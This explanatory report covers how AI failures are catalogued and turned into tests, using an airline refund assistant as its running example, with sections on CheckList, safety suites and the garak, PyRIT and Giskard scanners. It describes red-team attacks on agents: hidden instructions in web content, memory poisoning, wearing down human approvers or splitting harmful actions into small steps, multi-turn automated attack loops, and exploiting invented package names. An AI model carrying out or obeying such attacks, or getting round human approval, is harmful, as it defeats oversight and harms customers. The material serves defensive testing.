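| Session context contamination | Material from early in a long session biases later steps, though no single step sets off an alarm |
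| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the connection to outside tools, for example with a server that overrides the instructions of trusted ones |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan |

The update followed a year of red-team attacks on deployed agents. The testers succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. They wore down the approver with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. For example, if an airline requires an employee to approve large refunds, an attacker could request a series of small ones instead. In several engagements, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone approving a single step.

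Hidden instructions in outside content remained the most reliable way to compromise an agent. One successful injection could also plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they affected later sessions. For many of the most damaging attacks, testers first had to learn what tools the agent had, which they could often do just by asking it.

Microsoft describes these frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving rates, so a developer can't use them to estimate the risk to a particular product. Because the seven additions came from red teaming, they all concern attacks or information that helps an attacker, although the first version listed 11 safety failures, including hallucinations and misread instructions. A red team that spends its year attacking agents is unlikely to add accidental failures, such as an agent issuing a refund twice.

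The dates in Microsoft's account give a rough measure of the delay. The CVE list gained 99 flaws in MCP-related software during 2025, and Microsoft added the dedicated category between about 5 and 17 months after those flaws became public. OpenClaw, the agent in ATLAS's web-page case study, launched in January 2026, and its users created more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. Investigators soon found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace. Microsoft added the supply-chain category about five months after the launch. Goal hijacking had been on OWASP's agent list for six months before Microsoft gave it a separate category.

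The delay was partly in naming, since a tester in 2025 could already have filed a poisoned tool description under "function compromise and malicious functions" on Microsoft's list. But the list had no real equivalent for visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, so a developer who relied on the first version would probably have left them out. Other catalogues are still being updated to cover attacks on agents. On 9 November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released a draft taxonomy with a new index of these attacks and is taking comments until 18 December.

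### Efforts to standardise reporting

A researcher who finds that several models obey hidden text on web pages may have to fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE ATLAS's. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers told Longpre's team that to fix a failure they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text field.

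FLARE-AI, a proposed form for reporting AI flaws, starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which of up to 30 fields appear, and only six are compulsory. The form then produces a report that software can read. The reporter can keep it or send it to several recipients at once, such as the model's maker, a security agency and AVID.

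Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, and security researchers tried prototypes of the form on real flaws they had found earlier. Longpre's team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. It should help people disclose the flaws they find, but it can't help with failures that nobody notices, such as an undetected double refund.

A common form also needs agreement on what to count. Alhajjar and colleagues at RAND recommend clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and adding them to existing vulnerability lists. They sort weaknesses by the part of the system where they arise. They judge that training data carries the greatest overall risk, because poisoned data can affect a model wherever the model is used. A scan of the finished model could easily miss such a weakness.

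Such criteria are still at an early stage, as the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) shows. CWE is a companion to the CVE list and sorts flaws by type. In April 2026, its *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* listed four types, with a note that it was still difficult to separate attacks from the weaknesses behind them. For example, text planted on a hotel page to instruct a model is an attack, and the weakness behind it is that the model may treat any text it reads as an instruction. A catalogue of attacks could contain a hundred differently worded entries that all exploit this one weakness.

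Even the established system for cataloguing flaws in ordinary software can't keep up with its reports. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

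Since 15 April 2026 NIST has listed every CVE but prioritised only some. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), priority goes to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, that affect federal systems, or that are in critical software. NIST moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category, though users can email to ask it to process a particular flaw. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, with more automation as one option. For now, a flaw in a library that the airline's assistant uses might appear without a list of affected versions, and a tool that relies on that list could miss it.

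### The case against longer lists

Some catalogue entries are false, so a larger catalogue isn't necessarily more useful. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries had still reached the US government's database.

Counts of genuine entries can also mislead. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that separate databases may each record related events, so adding their totals can count one scandal several times. Entries also vary in detail, from a model card that names the exact kind of input that causes trouble to one that says only that the model "makes mistakes". *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found listed incidents that might not qualify under some definitions, and recommends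 regular quality audits.

The numbers are also a poor guide to how often failures happen. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific contributor often supplies many of an incident's reports in the AI Incident Database, so the amount of coverage isn't a reliable measure of an incident's importance.

The database's maintainers have good reasons for keeping duplicate reports under one incident number. McGregor explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that accounts often disagree and that varied wording helps people find the case in a search. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to help editors match new reports to existing incidents. The editors largely accept the criticism about detail. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) acknowledges that a collection is only as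 useful for preventing repeat incidents as its metadata, the structured information attached to each record.

Incident databases are weakest as evidence of how often harms occur. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* defends them as a starting point for estimating frequency, but an estimate also needs the number of times nothing went wrong. No incident database counts the conversations in which an airline's assistant stated the refund rules correctly, though the airline can count them in its own logs.

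## Turning a listed failure into test cases

The MIT repository has a category for false or misleading information, and the Air Canada ruling describes a customer who relied on such information. Neither is a test that an airline can run on its assistant. To turn either description into a test, a developer has to state what the assistant should do instead, choose inputs that might trigger the failure, vary them, and decide in advance which replies count as failures.

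Stating the expected behaviour usually takes the most thought. "The assistant must not mislead customers" is too vague, because two employees could disagree about whether a reply was misleading. They are much less likely to disagree about whether it meets the rule "every refund amount, deadline and condition in the reply must appear in the airline's current policy". The rule must also require the assistant to give the answer when the policy contains one. Otherwise, an assistant that replied "I can't help with that" to every customer would pass.

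Testers can write rules of this kind even for vague subjects, such as whether a model supports a user's learning. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues drew 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, each with an observable criterion and a label for whether the behaviour is good or bad. In 48,540 simulated conversations, ten models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1%. The majority view of human experts matched 83.3% of the automated verdicts they checked, so judges can still disagree about whether a behaviour meets a written criterion.

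### CheckList

Much of this practice comes from CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) for testing the language software of the time. Developers then usually measured a model's accuracy on examples set aside from the same collection as its training data. A model could score well and still fail on kinds of input missing from that collection, and a single percentage showed little about where it failed. Ribeiro and colleagues applied to language models a long-standing approach from software engineering, which is to check a program one behaviour at a time without examining its internal workings.

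CheckList is a grid of tests. The rows are language capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events and tolerance of typing errors. The columns are three types of test, and the tester fills in the cells that make sense for the task. Ribeiro and colleagues take their main examples from sentiment analysis, in which a model labels text as positive, negative or neutral.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. For instance, a model should not label "The food is not poor" as negative. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the model's output, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. If the tester adds "You are lame" to the end of the tweet, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive.

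Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either and can use thousands of real messages that nobody has labelled. The tester does need to decide how large a change in the model's score to tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues ignored changes of 0.1 or less.

Ribeiro and colleagues produced most of the simple examples from templates. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" has a list of words for each gap, and a program writes out every combination. A language model can supply words for the lists. When they left a gap in "I really ___ the flight", the model produced "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and a person then sorted these into positive and negative verbs.

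They ran the tests on three commercial sentiment services in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. The table gives some of the failure rates.

| Change or example | Test type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
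| Replace one place name with another | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Replace one person's name with another | Invariance | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so these figures don't describe the services' performance on ordinary text. They do show that a model with a high accuracy score can still fail often on particular kinds of sentences. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, correctly labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences with a negation in a standard test set, but they failed 74% and 30% of CheckList's examples in which neutral words came between the negation and the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

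Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether the method helps people find failures. They spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service, which already had its own tests for negation and a long history of customer bug reports. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. The study had no comparison group, so any five hours of fresh testing might have found some of these bugs.

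The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience of language software each had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. One group had no guidance, another had CheckList's descriptions of capabilities, and a third had both the descriptions and the template tools. The figures are averages per person.

| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
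|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated at least worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list of capabilities. Templates gave people about 40 times as many examples per test, but the number of serious bugs they found rose only from 5.5 to 6.2. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging for a developer with a catalogue of failures, because a good list of things to try may be more useful than a large number of prompts.

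### The same tests on newer models

The services tested in 2019 are now outdated, but testers still use all three test types. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) adapted CheckList for two large language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They altered 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions by hand, but used a script to add typing errors. On the chat messages, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the tests and Gemini passed 74% to 90%, depending on the kind of change. In one case, changing "This software is very complicated" to "This software is very complex" changed the label from negative to neutral.

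Some of the failures reflect a problem with the test more than with the model. GPT-4o labelled "I'm really hungry" as neutral and "I'm really starving" as negative, which Racharak and colleagues counted as an error, although many people would agree that starving is worse. Anyone who writes an invariance test is claiming that a change to the input shouldn't affect the output, and it is worth asking a second person whether that's true.

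A current example comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. In November 2026 it added 120 questions of this kind to its index of "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. The questions appear in several forms, with the options in a different order, new labels, or a negated question. A question scores 0 if the model's preferred option changes between forms. Otherwise, Artificial Analysis first rescales the probability *p* of the preferred option, so that a pure guess among *K* options counts as 0:

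(*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

The score is then 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest of these values. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% in one form of a yes-or-no question and 70% in another. The rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.4, so the question scores 0.6 even though the answer is "yes" both times. An airline might want this extra sensitivity if its assistant paid refunds only above a certain level of confidence.

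### Six hundred questions about refunds

Suppose the airline sells 12 types of fare and wants to test for invented refund rules. An employee lists ten situations in which customers ask for a refund, such as a missed connection, an illness or a death in the family. The employee then writes five templates, each asking in a different way, such as "I have a {fare} ticket and {situation}. Can I get a refund?" Filling in every combination gives 12 × 10 × 5 = 600 prompts.

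The correct refund depends on the fare and the situation but not on the phrasing, so the employee only has to write 120 answers rather than 600. Some will be refund rules from the policy. Others will be "the policy doesn't cover this", and in those cases the assistant should say that it doesn't know or pass the customer to a member of staff. The suite needs both kinds, because the uncovered cases test whether the assistant invents a rule, and the covered cases catch an assistant that avoids mistakes by never answering.

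The five phrasings should differ in more than politeness. One could be full of typing errors, and another could assume the wrong answer, for example by asking which form to use for a claim within 90 days of travel. An assistant that answers a neutral question correctly may still agree with a customer who sounds certain. In Liu and colleagues' test, changing one phrase was enough to make a model retry unsafely, so the airline shouldn't rely on a single wording.

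A reply fails if it contains an amount, deadline or condition that isn't in the policy. A reply that gives no answer when the policy has one gets a separate mark, because the airline would fix that problem differently. The grader, whether a person or a program, will make some mistakes. The 600 prompts share so much of their text that they are weaker statistical evidence than 600 unrelated customer questions would be.

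The airline can add an invariance test by sending each prompt twice with different passenger names and checking that the answer stays the same. The two replies will rarely match word for word, so the tester should compare only the amount, the deadline and whether the passenger qualifies. Rabanser and colleagues found that a model can also change its answer between identical runs, so the tester should repeat some prompts with the same name. If the answers differ just as often when the name stays the same, the name probably isn't the cause.

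Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out unequal treatment. *FairStress*, a benchmark that the research institute Ai2 released in October 2026, found demographic differences in how models explain and defend their decisions, even when the decisions look fair. The airline's assistant might refuse the same refund to two passengers but apologise to one and lecture the other. A test that compares only refund amounts would miss the difference.

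For a directional test, the airline can add "non-refundable" to the description of the ticket and check that the promised refund does not become larger. The test should not require a smaller refund, because the policy may give every passenger a full refund if the airline cancelled the flight.

These two tests can't replace the 120 written answers. An assistant that promised everybody a full refund would pass both, since neither the name nor the word "non-refundable" would change its reply.

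### Choosing from a million combinations

Real conversations vary in more than fare, situation and phrasing. The airline may also want to vary the language, the payment method, the time left before departure, the customer's membership level, the country of purchase, the number of earlier messages and whether the customer is travelling with others, which makes ten factors in total. With four values for each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to grade carefully.

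Pairwise selection is a standard way to reduce the number of combinations to test. The tester makes sure only that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. In a smaller example, three factors with two values each have eight combinations, but the four prompts below contain every possible pair of values.

| Prompt | Fare | Language | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
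| 1 | Refundable | English | Logged in |
| 2 | Refundable | French | Guest |
| 3 | Non-refundable | English | Guest |
| 4 | Non-refundable | French | Logged in |

Ten factors can be paired in 45 ways. With four values per factor, each pairing has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in all. A single prompt sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of the 720. If no pair appeared twice, 16 prompts would be enough. Some repetition is unavoidable, but a program can find a few dozen prompts that cover all 720.

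The method works well when a failure depends on one or two factors. If the assistant gets the rules wrong whenever a customer writes in French about a non-refundable fare, one of the prompts will contain that pair. The tester won't immediately know which of the prompt's 45 pairs caused the failure, but can find out by changing one factor at a time.

The method can miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. In the small example, no prompt has a guest asking in French about a non-refundable fare, although every two of those values appear together in some prompt. Ten factors give 7,680 triples of values, and 30 prompts can contain at most 3,600 of them, so more than half would go untested. The 30 prompts would be only about 0.003% of all full combinations. The method also doesn't test values that the tester left out, such as a fifth language, or factors that nobody thought of.

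A pair may also cause a failure only some of the time. In a set of 30 prompts, each pair appears about twice on average. If a pair makes the assistant fail one time in five, two attempts will both pass 64% of the time. The airline could run the whole set several times and still use far fewer than a million prompts. It should also test dangerous combinations directly, such as a large refund to a new card, rather than rely on the selection program to include them.

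### Ready-made suites

Public test suites already cover failures that nearly every application should avoid, such as helping with violence or encouraging self-harm, so a developer doesn't have to write tests for them. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the smallest, has 100 prompts that a model should refuse in almost any application, covering five areas of harm. Patronus AI's *Safety Research* reports results for 15 models. Some gave no unsafe responses, but most gave them to more than 20% of the prompts, and the worst to more than half. Adding an instruction to behave safely substantially reduced the number of unsafe responses but didn't eliminate them.

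A suite of 100 prompts is small enough to run after every change to the assistant's instructions, and one person can read all the replies in an afternoon. But it has only about 20 prompts for each area of harm, so it works best as a quick check for serious weaknesses.

The most ambitious public suite comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that also runs widely used tests of computing speed. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial version that defines 13 categories of hazard and tests for seven of them, including violent crimes, hate and self-harm. It leaves the other six, which include privacy, defamation and specialist advice, for later.

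That version used 32 templates to turn 725 sentence fragments written by experts, such as "run an online scam", into 43,090 prompts. The templates represent different ways of talking to a model, from asking for instructions to mentioning something the user once did. Hate accounted for 27,250 of the prompts, or 63%, because some templates also inserted the names of many groups of people. A simple average over all the prompts would mostly have measured how a model handles hate. Vidgen and colleagues avoided this by grading each category separately and using the worst grade as the overall result.

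The developers warned readers not to use the trial version to judge whether a system is safe. It covered an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and they noted that a good result would not necessarily apply to other uses, such as customer service. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers found a series of problems that could give users a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them.

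The result was AILuminate. Its first full version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), has 12 hazard categories and 24,000 prompts, divided equally into a practice set and an official set. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. MLCommons keeps the official set secret so that developers can't train a model to pass its prompts. Half of the prompts imitate a user who openly asks for something harmful, and the other half imitate a user who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None of the prompts imitate an expert attacker, and every test ends after one reply.

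AILuminate also has a written rule for each category. A reply may describe violent crimes or give facts about them, for example, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse them. The rule for financial, medical, legal and electoral advice is less useful to an airline, because Ghosh and colleagues tell graders to ignore whether the advice is true. A reply passes if it warns that the advice may be unreliable and suggests consulting a professional. If graders treated a reply about refunds as legal advice at all, an assistant could invent a refund rule and still pass by adding the warning and recommending a lawyer, so the airline would still need its own 600 prompts.

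The suite has grown since then. In 2026, MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reported 59,624 prompts, 477 images and 109 tested models. The safety test is available in English, French and Chinese. A separate jailbreak test, in English only, uses text alone or text with an image to measure how far a system's safety falls below its ordinary result when it is attacked. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under attack. An airline that looked only at the ordinary grade would overestimate how safely its assistant responds to customers who are trying to trick it.

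MLCommons is also working on a standard for the reliability of agents, which would be closer to the airline's needs than a test of conversation alone. The assistant could refund a customer twice and still send a reply that looks normal.

### Requests that a model should answer

Neither SimpleSafetyTests nor AILuminate counts needless refusals as failures. To catch them, a developer needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, the best-known public suite of this kind, contains safe prompts with alarming words or subjects as well as unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering or refusing every prompt.

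Several larger collections now include it. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests and three other suites to compare 24 models. Not every benchmark measures needless refusals. The trial version of the MLCommons benchmark had 5,040 prompts from ordinary users with no bad intentions, and Vidgen and colleagues pointed out that these could reveal such refusals. But they didn't have the resources to judge whether each refusal was justified, so they counted only unsafe replies.

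The airline can write its own pairs. For example, its assistant should tell a passenger how to pack kitchen knives in a checked suitcase but refuse to explain how to get one through security into the cabin. Other harmless requests that the assistant might wrongly refuse include questions about travelling with a relative's ashes, carrying insulin needles, or flying with an unloaded hunting rifle. The airline should report the two failure rates separately, because a change that reduces unsafe replies may increase needless refusals, and a combined score could hide that increase.

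### What public datasets leave out

Public test material is plentiful. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. They found the datasets by starting with a list on a public website, asking other researchers for suggestions, and following references from one publication to the next.

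Of the collection's 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are only in English and ten are only in Chinese. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its prompts are machine translations from English. The other 143 together cover 31 languages. AILuminate's French and Chinese versions have since helped a little, but an airline that serves customers in Turkish or Portuguese will probably have to write many of its own tests. Translating the English tests is a reasonable start, though the translations won't include real customers' slang or spelling mistakes.

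Much of the material is also artificial. People wrote templates for 26 of the 144 datasets, and language models generated all the prompts in 21 of the 102 released since 2023. About half of the 144 are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few contain people's natural conversations with a model. Röttger and colleagues doubt that templates and generated text can reproduce how messy and varied real use is. New datasets also increasingly reuse old ones, and 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their material from earlier work.

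Developers use surprisingly few of the open safety datasets. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the announcements and technical reports for 29 leading models in July 2024. Developers reported no safety tests for 13 of the models, and the tests they reported for the other 16 varied widely. For 11 of those 16, they used private test data that outsiders can't examine. Across all 29 releases, developers reported results on 14 of the open datasets, and six of these appeared only once. The most popular, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, and many developers present it as a test of ability instead of safety.

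The number of datasets in use has barely grown, though many more are available. An earlier version of the review, which Kaiyom and colleagues cite, found 102 datasets, 12 of which developers of leading models were using in March 2024. The later version found 144, with 14 in use. Private tests may be better than public ones in some respects, because their prompts are less likely to end up in a model's training data. But a company choosing between two models can't compare them if each developer reports a different private test.

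An airline's own records are probably the best remedy for artificial prompts. Even a new assistant usually replaces a call centre or an email inbox, where past messages show how customers ask for refunds. With names and booking details removed, a few hundred of these messages could supply better phrasings than an employee would invent, including long, angry messages that mention the refund only in the last line.

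## How scanning tools run the tests

The airline could write a short program to send its 600 refund prompts and save the replies. Free scanning tools already do this, and they include ready-made tests for common weaknesses such as jailbreaks and hidden instructions. garak mostly sends prewritten prompts. PyRIT uses one model to attack another over several turns, and Giskard writes tests from a description of the application.

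### Inside a garak run

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.18.0 of the tool, which was current in early December 2026 and has more than 190 probes. The scanner can test a model on its own or a whole application. The table shows its main components, with examples of what each might do at the airline.

| Component | What it does | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Passes prompts to the system under test and collects the replies | Connects to the address where the assistant receives messages |
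| Probe | Sends prompts meant to bring out one failure mode | Gives the assistant a text with an instruction hidden in it |
| Buff | Alters prompts before they go out | Translates the text into French |
| Detector | Looks for one kind of failure in each reply | Searches the reply for a phrase that the hidden instruction asked for |
| Harness | Chooses the probes and detectors and runs them together | Pairs the hidden-instruction probe with its detectors |
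| Evaluator | Turns the detectors' judgements into pass and failure counts | Counts 12 failures in 500 replies |

The "generator" is whatever produces the replies, and it can be any Python function that takes in text and returns text. The name is confusing because the generator doesn't write the attacks. Someone who has written a new probe can try it on a dummy generator that returns nothing, which checks the code without running a real model.

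By default, the harness runs each probe with the detectors the probe's developer recommended. garak's *Managing it* describes an alternative that runs every selected probe with every selected detector. Ten probes and eight detectors would give 80 combinations, many of them pointless, such as checking a refund answer for malicious code.

During the run, garak records each prompt twice in a detailed log, once when the replies arrive and again after grading. garak's *Reporting* lists two other outputs, a hit log containing only the attempts that a detector marked as failures and a web page that summarises the scores.

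The hit log can be very long. Derczynski and colleagues got 11,426 entries from a single scan of a GPT-3.5 model, with ten replies per prompt. Many entries share a cause, so they need sorting before anyone can act on them. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security flaws, can import the log. According to DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, the program merges all hits with the same probe, detector and system under test into one finding and records how often each finding occurred.

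### One probe from prompt to report

Programmers often use packages, pieces of ready-made code that they download by name from public collections. A language model asked for code sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices this can publish malicious code under the invented name, and the next programmer who follows the model's advice will install it. garak has probes that test for this failure in seven programming languages, including Python, JavaScript and Rust.

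The Python probe asks the model for code, and the generator sends each request five times. Suppose one reply loads a real package, "requests", and one the model made up, "airfare_rules_easy". The detector compares both names with Python's standard library and with a saved list of packages from PyPI, the main public collection. It doesn't find the second name, so it scores the reply 1, a hit. A reply with only real packages scores 0.

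If the probe had 100 prompts, the run would produce 500 replies. If 40 of them were hits, the line for this probe and detector would show FAIL, 460/500 (replies that passed out of the total) and an attack success rate of 8%. The 40 bad replies would go into the hit log, where a programmer could read the invented names.

The saved list causes some errors. The garak detector's documentation dates the Python list to 31 October 2024, so a real package that first appeared in 2026 would count as a hit. A newer list would remove that false alarm but create a worse problem, because it would include any invented name that an attacker had already registered, and the detector would miss it. With a list that predates the attack, the detector catches these names, so a tester might reasonably keep the old list and check the hits by hand.

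### The same results under different headings

A tester can sort garak's results by probe family or by a public taxonomy, using the tags on each probe. The package probes have tags for OWASP numbers 2 and 9 but no AVID tag. An example probe in garak's *Writing a Probe* has tags for both OWASP number 1, prompt injection, and an AVID security category.

The summary page grades results from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each group gets the lowest grade among its results so that good results can't hide a serious failure. Suppose a scan used only these two probes, and the package probe got a 1 and the injection probe got a 4.

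| Grouping | What the top of the report shows |
|---|---|
| By probe family | One family at 1 and one at 4 |
| By OWASP number | Two categories at 1 and one at 4 |
| By AVID category | One security category at 4, with the package failure outside every AVID category |

A manager who read only the AVID headings might think the model had done well, while one who read only the OWASP headings might see two separate problems where there is one. Derczynski and colleagues therefore advise choosing a taxonomy that suits the application.

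The OWASP numbers can also mislead, because their meaning has changed. In the 2023 list, number 2 was insecure handling of a model's output, which fits code that loads a dangerous package. In the 2025 list, it is disclosure of sensitive information, which has little to do with such code.

The grades combine an absolute and a relative result. For the relative one, garak subtracts the average pass rate of a set of recent models from the system's pass rate, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the models' rates. garak's *Calibration* warns that a system can do well on this measure and still fail often. If the comparison models pass 30% of a probe's tests on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a system that passes 42% scores +1.2, which counts as much better than average even though 58% of the attacks on it succeed.

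garak can also reduce a whole scan to one number. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains that the method takes the lower of the absolute and relative grades for each probe and detector. It then calculates a harmonic mean for each of the two most important tiers of probes and gives the first tier twice the weight of the second. A harmonic mean is pulled down sharply by low values. Grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. If the second tier's mean was 4, the final score would be (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3 = 3.0. The developers still call relying on this score instead of the full report "a security risk".

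Scores from different probes aren't comparable. Asked in garak's *Going further* whether the results have scientific validity, the developers begin their answer with "No" and explain that the probes share no common scale. A 5% failure rate on invented software packages might be worse than a 20% rate on mild insults.

### Why each prompt goes out several times

Because a model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, garak sends each prompt five times by default. Five attempts are far too few to reliably catch rare failures. If a prompt makes the model fail once in 100 attempts, all five replies will look fine 95% of the time.

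Repeating each prompt also shows whether an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. For example, a tool might send each of two assistants five attack prompts, five times per prompt. The first assistant fails once on every prompt, while the second fails all five times on one prompt and never on the others. Both have an attack success rate of 20% (five failures in 25 replies), but an attacker with five tries could make the first assistant fail with any of the prompts and the second with only one.

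garak separates the two cases with a measure called hit@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It adapts the formula from tests of models that write code. For a prompt with *n* replies, of which *c* are failures, the estimate is:

hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one failure in five replies, hit@1 is 0.2, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, and hit@5 is 1. Averaged over the prompts, hit@5 is 100% for the first assistant and 20% for the second. For the airline's refund tool, hit@5 is more relevant than hit@1, because a dishonest customer can start as many conversations as he likes.

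For each attack success rate based on at least 30 results, garak also estimates a range of plausible values. That range accounts for the detector's mistakes only if somebody has measured how often it makes them. Otherwise, garak calculates the range as if the detector made no mistakes.

### PyRIT's attack loop

*PyRIT* is a toolkit that Microsoft's AI red team built and maintains with outside contributors. Version 1.2.1, current in early December 2026, includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for human testers, and a Python library for building attacks. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report that the team had used *PyRIT* in more than 100 operations by October 2024.

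Several parts of PyRIT resemble garak's. A "target" receives the messages, "converters" alter them as garak's buffs do, and a "scorer" grades the responses. PyRIT's memory stores every exchange, including each message before and after conversion, so a tester can still read a request that a converter encoded or translated.

In the basic multi-turn attack, these parts work in a loop:

1. The tester writes an objective, such as getting the airline's assistant to promise a refund that the policy excludes.
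2. An attacking model writes a message intended to achieve it.
3. PyRIT applies any converters and sends the message to the assistant.
4. A scorer decides whether the reply meets the objective.
5. If it doesn't, the attacking model reads the reply and the scorer's feedback and writes another message.

The loop ends when the attack succeeds or reaches a maximum number of turns, which is ten by default in PyRIT. If a filter blocks a message, PyRIT prompts the attacking model to rewrite it.

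Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried the loop on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. With GPT-4o as the attacking model, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four levels. This shows that the loop works, but it is weak evidence about long conversations, because Gandalf doesn't remember earlier messages. According to PyRIT's *Attack*, multi-turn attacks tend to work better against systems that remember them, as a customer-service assistant normally would.

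A target can also be something a model will later read, such as a website or an email inbox. The airline could therefore use PyRIT to plant the hidden instruction when testing the hotel attack.

### Giskard's tests from a description

A general scanner has no built-in information about a particular application, such as the fact that the airline's assistant handles refunds. In version 3 of Giskard, an open-source testing library from a company of the same name, the tester supplies the application, its languages and a short description, such as "a customer support chatbot for an e-commerce platform". The scan then generates tests that fit the application.

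The approach dates from version 2, which used a model to turn the description into requirements and write inputs that might lead the assistant to break them. For the airline, one requirement might be that the assistant never reveals another passenger's booking. The inputs could include a customer who claims to be the passenger's husband and one who says she works at the airport. A powerful model, GPT-4 at the time, then judged whether the replies met the requirements. Giskard's *LLM Vulnerabilities* defends this by arguing that judging whether a text meets a requirement is generally easier than writing one that does.

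The tests depend heavily on the description. If the airline writes "answers questions about flights" and leaves out the refund tool, the scan will probably not test refunds. The tester should list what the assistant can do as well as what it is for. Version 3 also has a separate quality scan, which uses the company's own documents and is probably better at finding invented refund rules.

Giskard's *LLM scan* explains that version 2 also sent the test data and the application's replies to an outside model provider unless the tester ran the judging model in-house. An airline that uses an outside model should test with fictional passenger data.

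A version 3 scan produces an ordinary test suite that the airline can save and run again. Giskard recommends using the scan to find unknown weaknesses and a companion library, Checks, to write tests for behaviour the developer already cares about. The airline's 600 prompts would belong in Checks.

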